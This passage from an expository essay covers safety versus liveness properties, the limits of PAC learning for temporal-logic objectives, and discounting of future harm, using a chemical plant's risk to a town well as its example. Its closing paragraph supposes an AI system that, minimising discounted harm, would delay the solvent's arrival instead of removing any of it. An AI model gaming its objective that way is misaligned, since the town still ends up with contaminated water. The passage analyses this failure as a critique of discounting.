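| The owners eventually close the plant with a chance of at least 90% | P(F d) ≥ 0.9 | liveness |

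If a tree violates the first requirement, the chance of contamination exceeds 1% at some finite depth, and nothing further down can lower it. The second requirement is not a safety property, for the same reason as the strict limit on total releases. If the probability that contamination first occurs in year 1 is 0.5%, and this probability halves each year, the total reaches 1% only in the limit. Similarly, a constant yearly risk violates the third requirement, but the chance of a clean well is positive at every finite depth and zero only in the limit.

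Katoen and colleagues prove that every requirement on trees is again the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. They also show that the safety properties are exactly those for which every violation has a finite counterexample. For the 1% limit, such a counterexample is a finite set of finite histories that end in contamination and have a total probability above 1%.

But the town sees only one branch of the tree, and it can't see the probabilities. A single contaminated year refutes G ¬c, but it doesn't refute P(F c) ≤ 0.01, because an event with a 1% chance can happen. So if the owners replace "never" with a bound on probability, one disaster can no longer disprove their claim. If 50 of 1,000 similar plants contaminated their wells, that would be strong evidence against the 1% limit, though not a logical refutation. We can't observe a sample like that for human extinction,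 so the evidence for a bound on its probability has to come from the model.

### What data can establish

Where trials can be repeated, a record without failures puts a probable upper limit on the risk per trial. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a human to intervene probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. A car with exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure, so 95% confidence requires about 3 million failure-free miles. But no such record shows that the rate is zero, and any constant rate above zero eventually leads to a failure.

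An AI system that learns by trial and error faces the same difficulty. The usual standard for a learning method, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires that after a reasonable number of samples the method produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a requirement in temporal logic is learnable in this sense, in every environment, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is met. "The well stays clean for five years" meets this condition, but "the well is never contaminated" and "the owners eventually decommission the plant" do not.

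Their argument uses two environments that look the same until a rare event happens. To adapt it to the plant, suppose an AI system applies one of two sealants to the tank each week. Each application of the right sealant has a small chance p of sealing the tank for good, and each application of the wrong one has the same chance of cracking it for good. Otherwise nothing changes. The right sealant keeps the tank from ever cracking, while the wrong one is certain to crack it eventually. Until a test shows a seal or a crack, the system can only guess which is which. Yang and colleagues show that the number of samples N must satisfy

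N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For 90% confidence, this means about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the system doesn't know p, no number of samples is certain to be enough. Over ten weeks this hardly matters, because if p is one in a million, even the wrong sealant has only a 0.001% chance of cracking the tank. Events too rare to show up in the data can safely be ignored over a short period, but they can decide the outcome over unlimited time.

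Yang and colleagues tested several existing learning algorithms and also found that the rarer the decisive event was, the more samples the algorithms needed. Some researchers had avoided this problem by adding assumptions. For example, if one knows the smallest probability of any possible event, one can calculate how many samples are enough. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) instead uses the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy comes to satisfy a requirement over unlimited time. A PAC algorithm exists when this quantity is supplied as an extra parameter.

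These results are useful when engineers have good reasons for the extra assumption, as they may for a machine whose parts they understand. For catastrophes, people often dispute the assumption itself. Assuming that no event in the model has a probability below one in a million means assuming that nothing rarer needs attention, and the data can't confirm that.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes several other methods, which replace a temporal requirement with a substitute objective that has adjustable settings. The best policy for the substitute is also best for the original requirement only as the settings approach a limit they can never reach.

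### Discounting later harm

Discounting, which made the cap on total damage confirmable, is one way to change the objective. It reduces the weight of later harm gradually instead of ignoring all harm after a fixed window. At 3% a year, harm in year i has weight 1/1.03ⁱ, so harm in year 50 counts for about 23% of the same harm today, and harm in year 100 for about 5%.

Discounting again helps mathematically because late years hardly affect the total. If the same harm occurs every year forever, a simulation of the first 156 years captures more than 99% of it. Yang and colleagues note that learning algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards, and that Littman and others had already argued for a discounted version of temporal logic.

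Discounting also gives a finite cost to risks that never go away. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, so that one is certain eventually. Its expected discounted cost is

0.001 / (0.03 + 0.001) ≈ 3.2%

of the cost of the same catastrophe today. This number is useful for comparing policies, but it treats an inevitable catastrophe as a minor expense. The result depends mostly on the discount rate, which says nothing about how bad the catastrophe would be for the people who live through it.

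One possible reason to discount future harm is that the future may not arrive. A discount rate of 3% a year has the same effect as assuming that each year has a 2.9% chance of being the last in which anything matters. If the only reason to discount is a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, the rate should be about 0.1%, and harm in year 50 would count 95% as much as the same harm today.

Discounting makes harms small if they come after long delays or never end. If the solvent takes 10 years to reach the well, the contamination keeps 74% of its weight. If it takes 500 years, the harm would have to be 2.6 million times as great to count as much as harm today. Permanent stagnation that begins in year 200 counts for about as much as 34 days of the same stagnation now.

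An AI system that minimises discounted harm also has a reason to delay harm instead of preventing it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a delay of about 23 years halves the weight given to a harm. If the system at the plant could either remove half the solvent or slow all of it down by 24 years, it would choose the delay, and all of the solvent would still reach the town's water.
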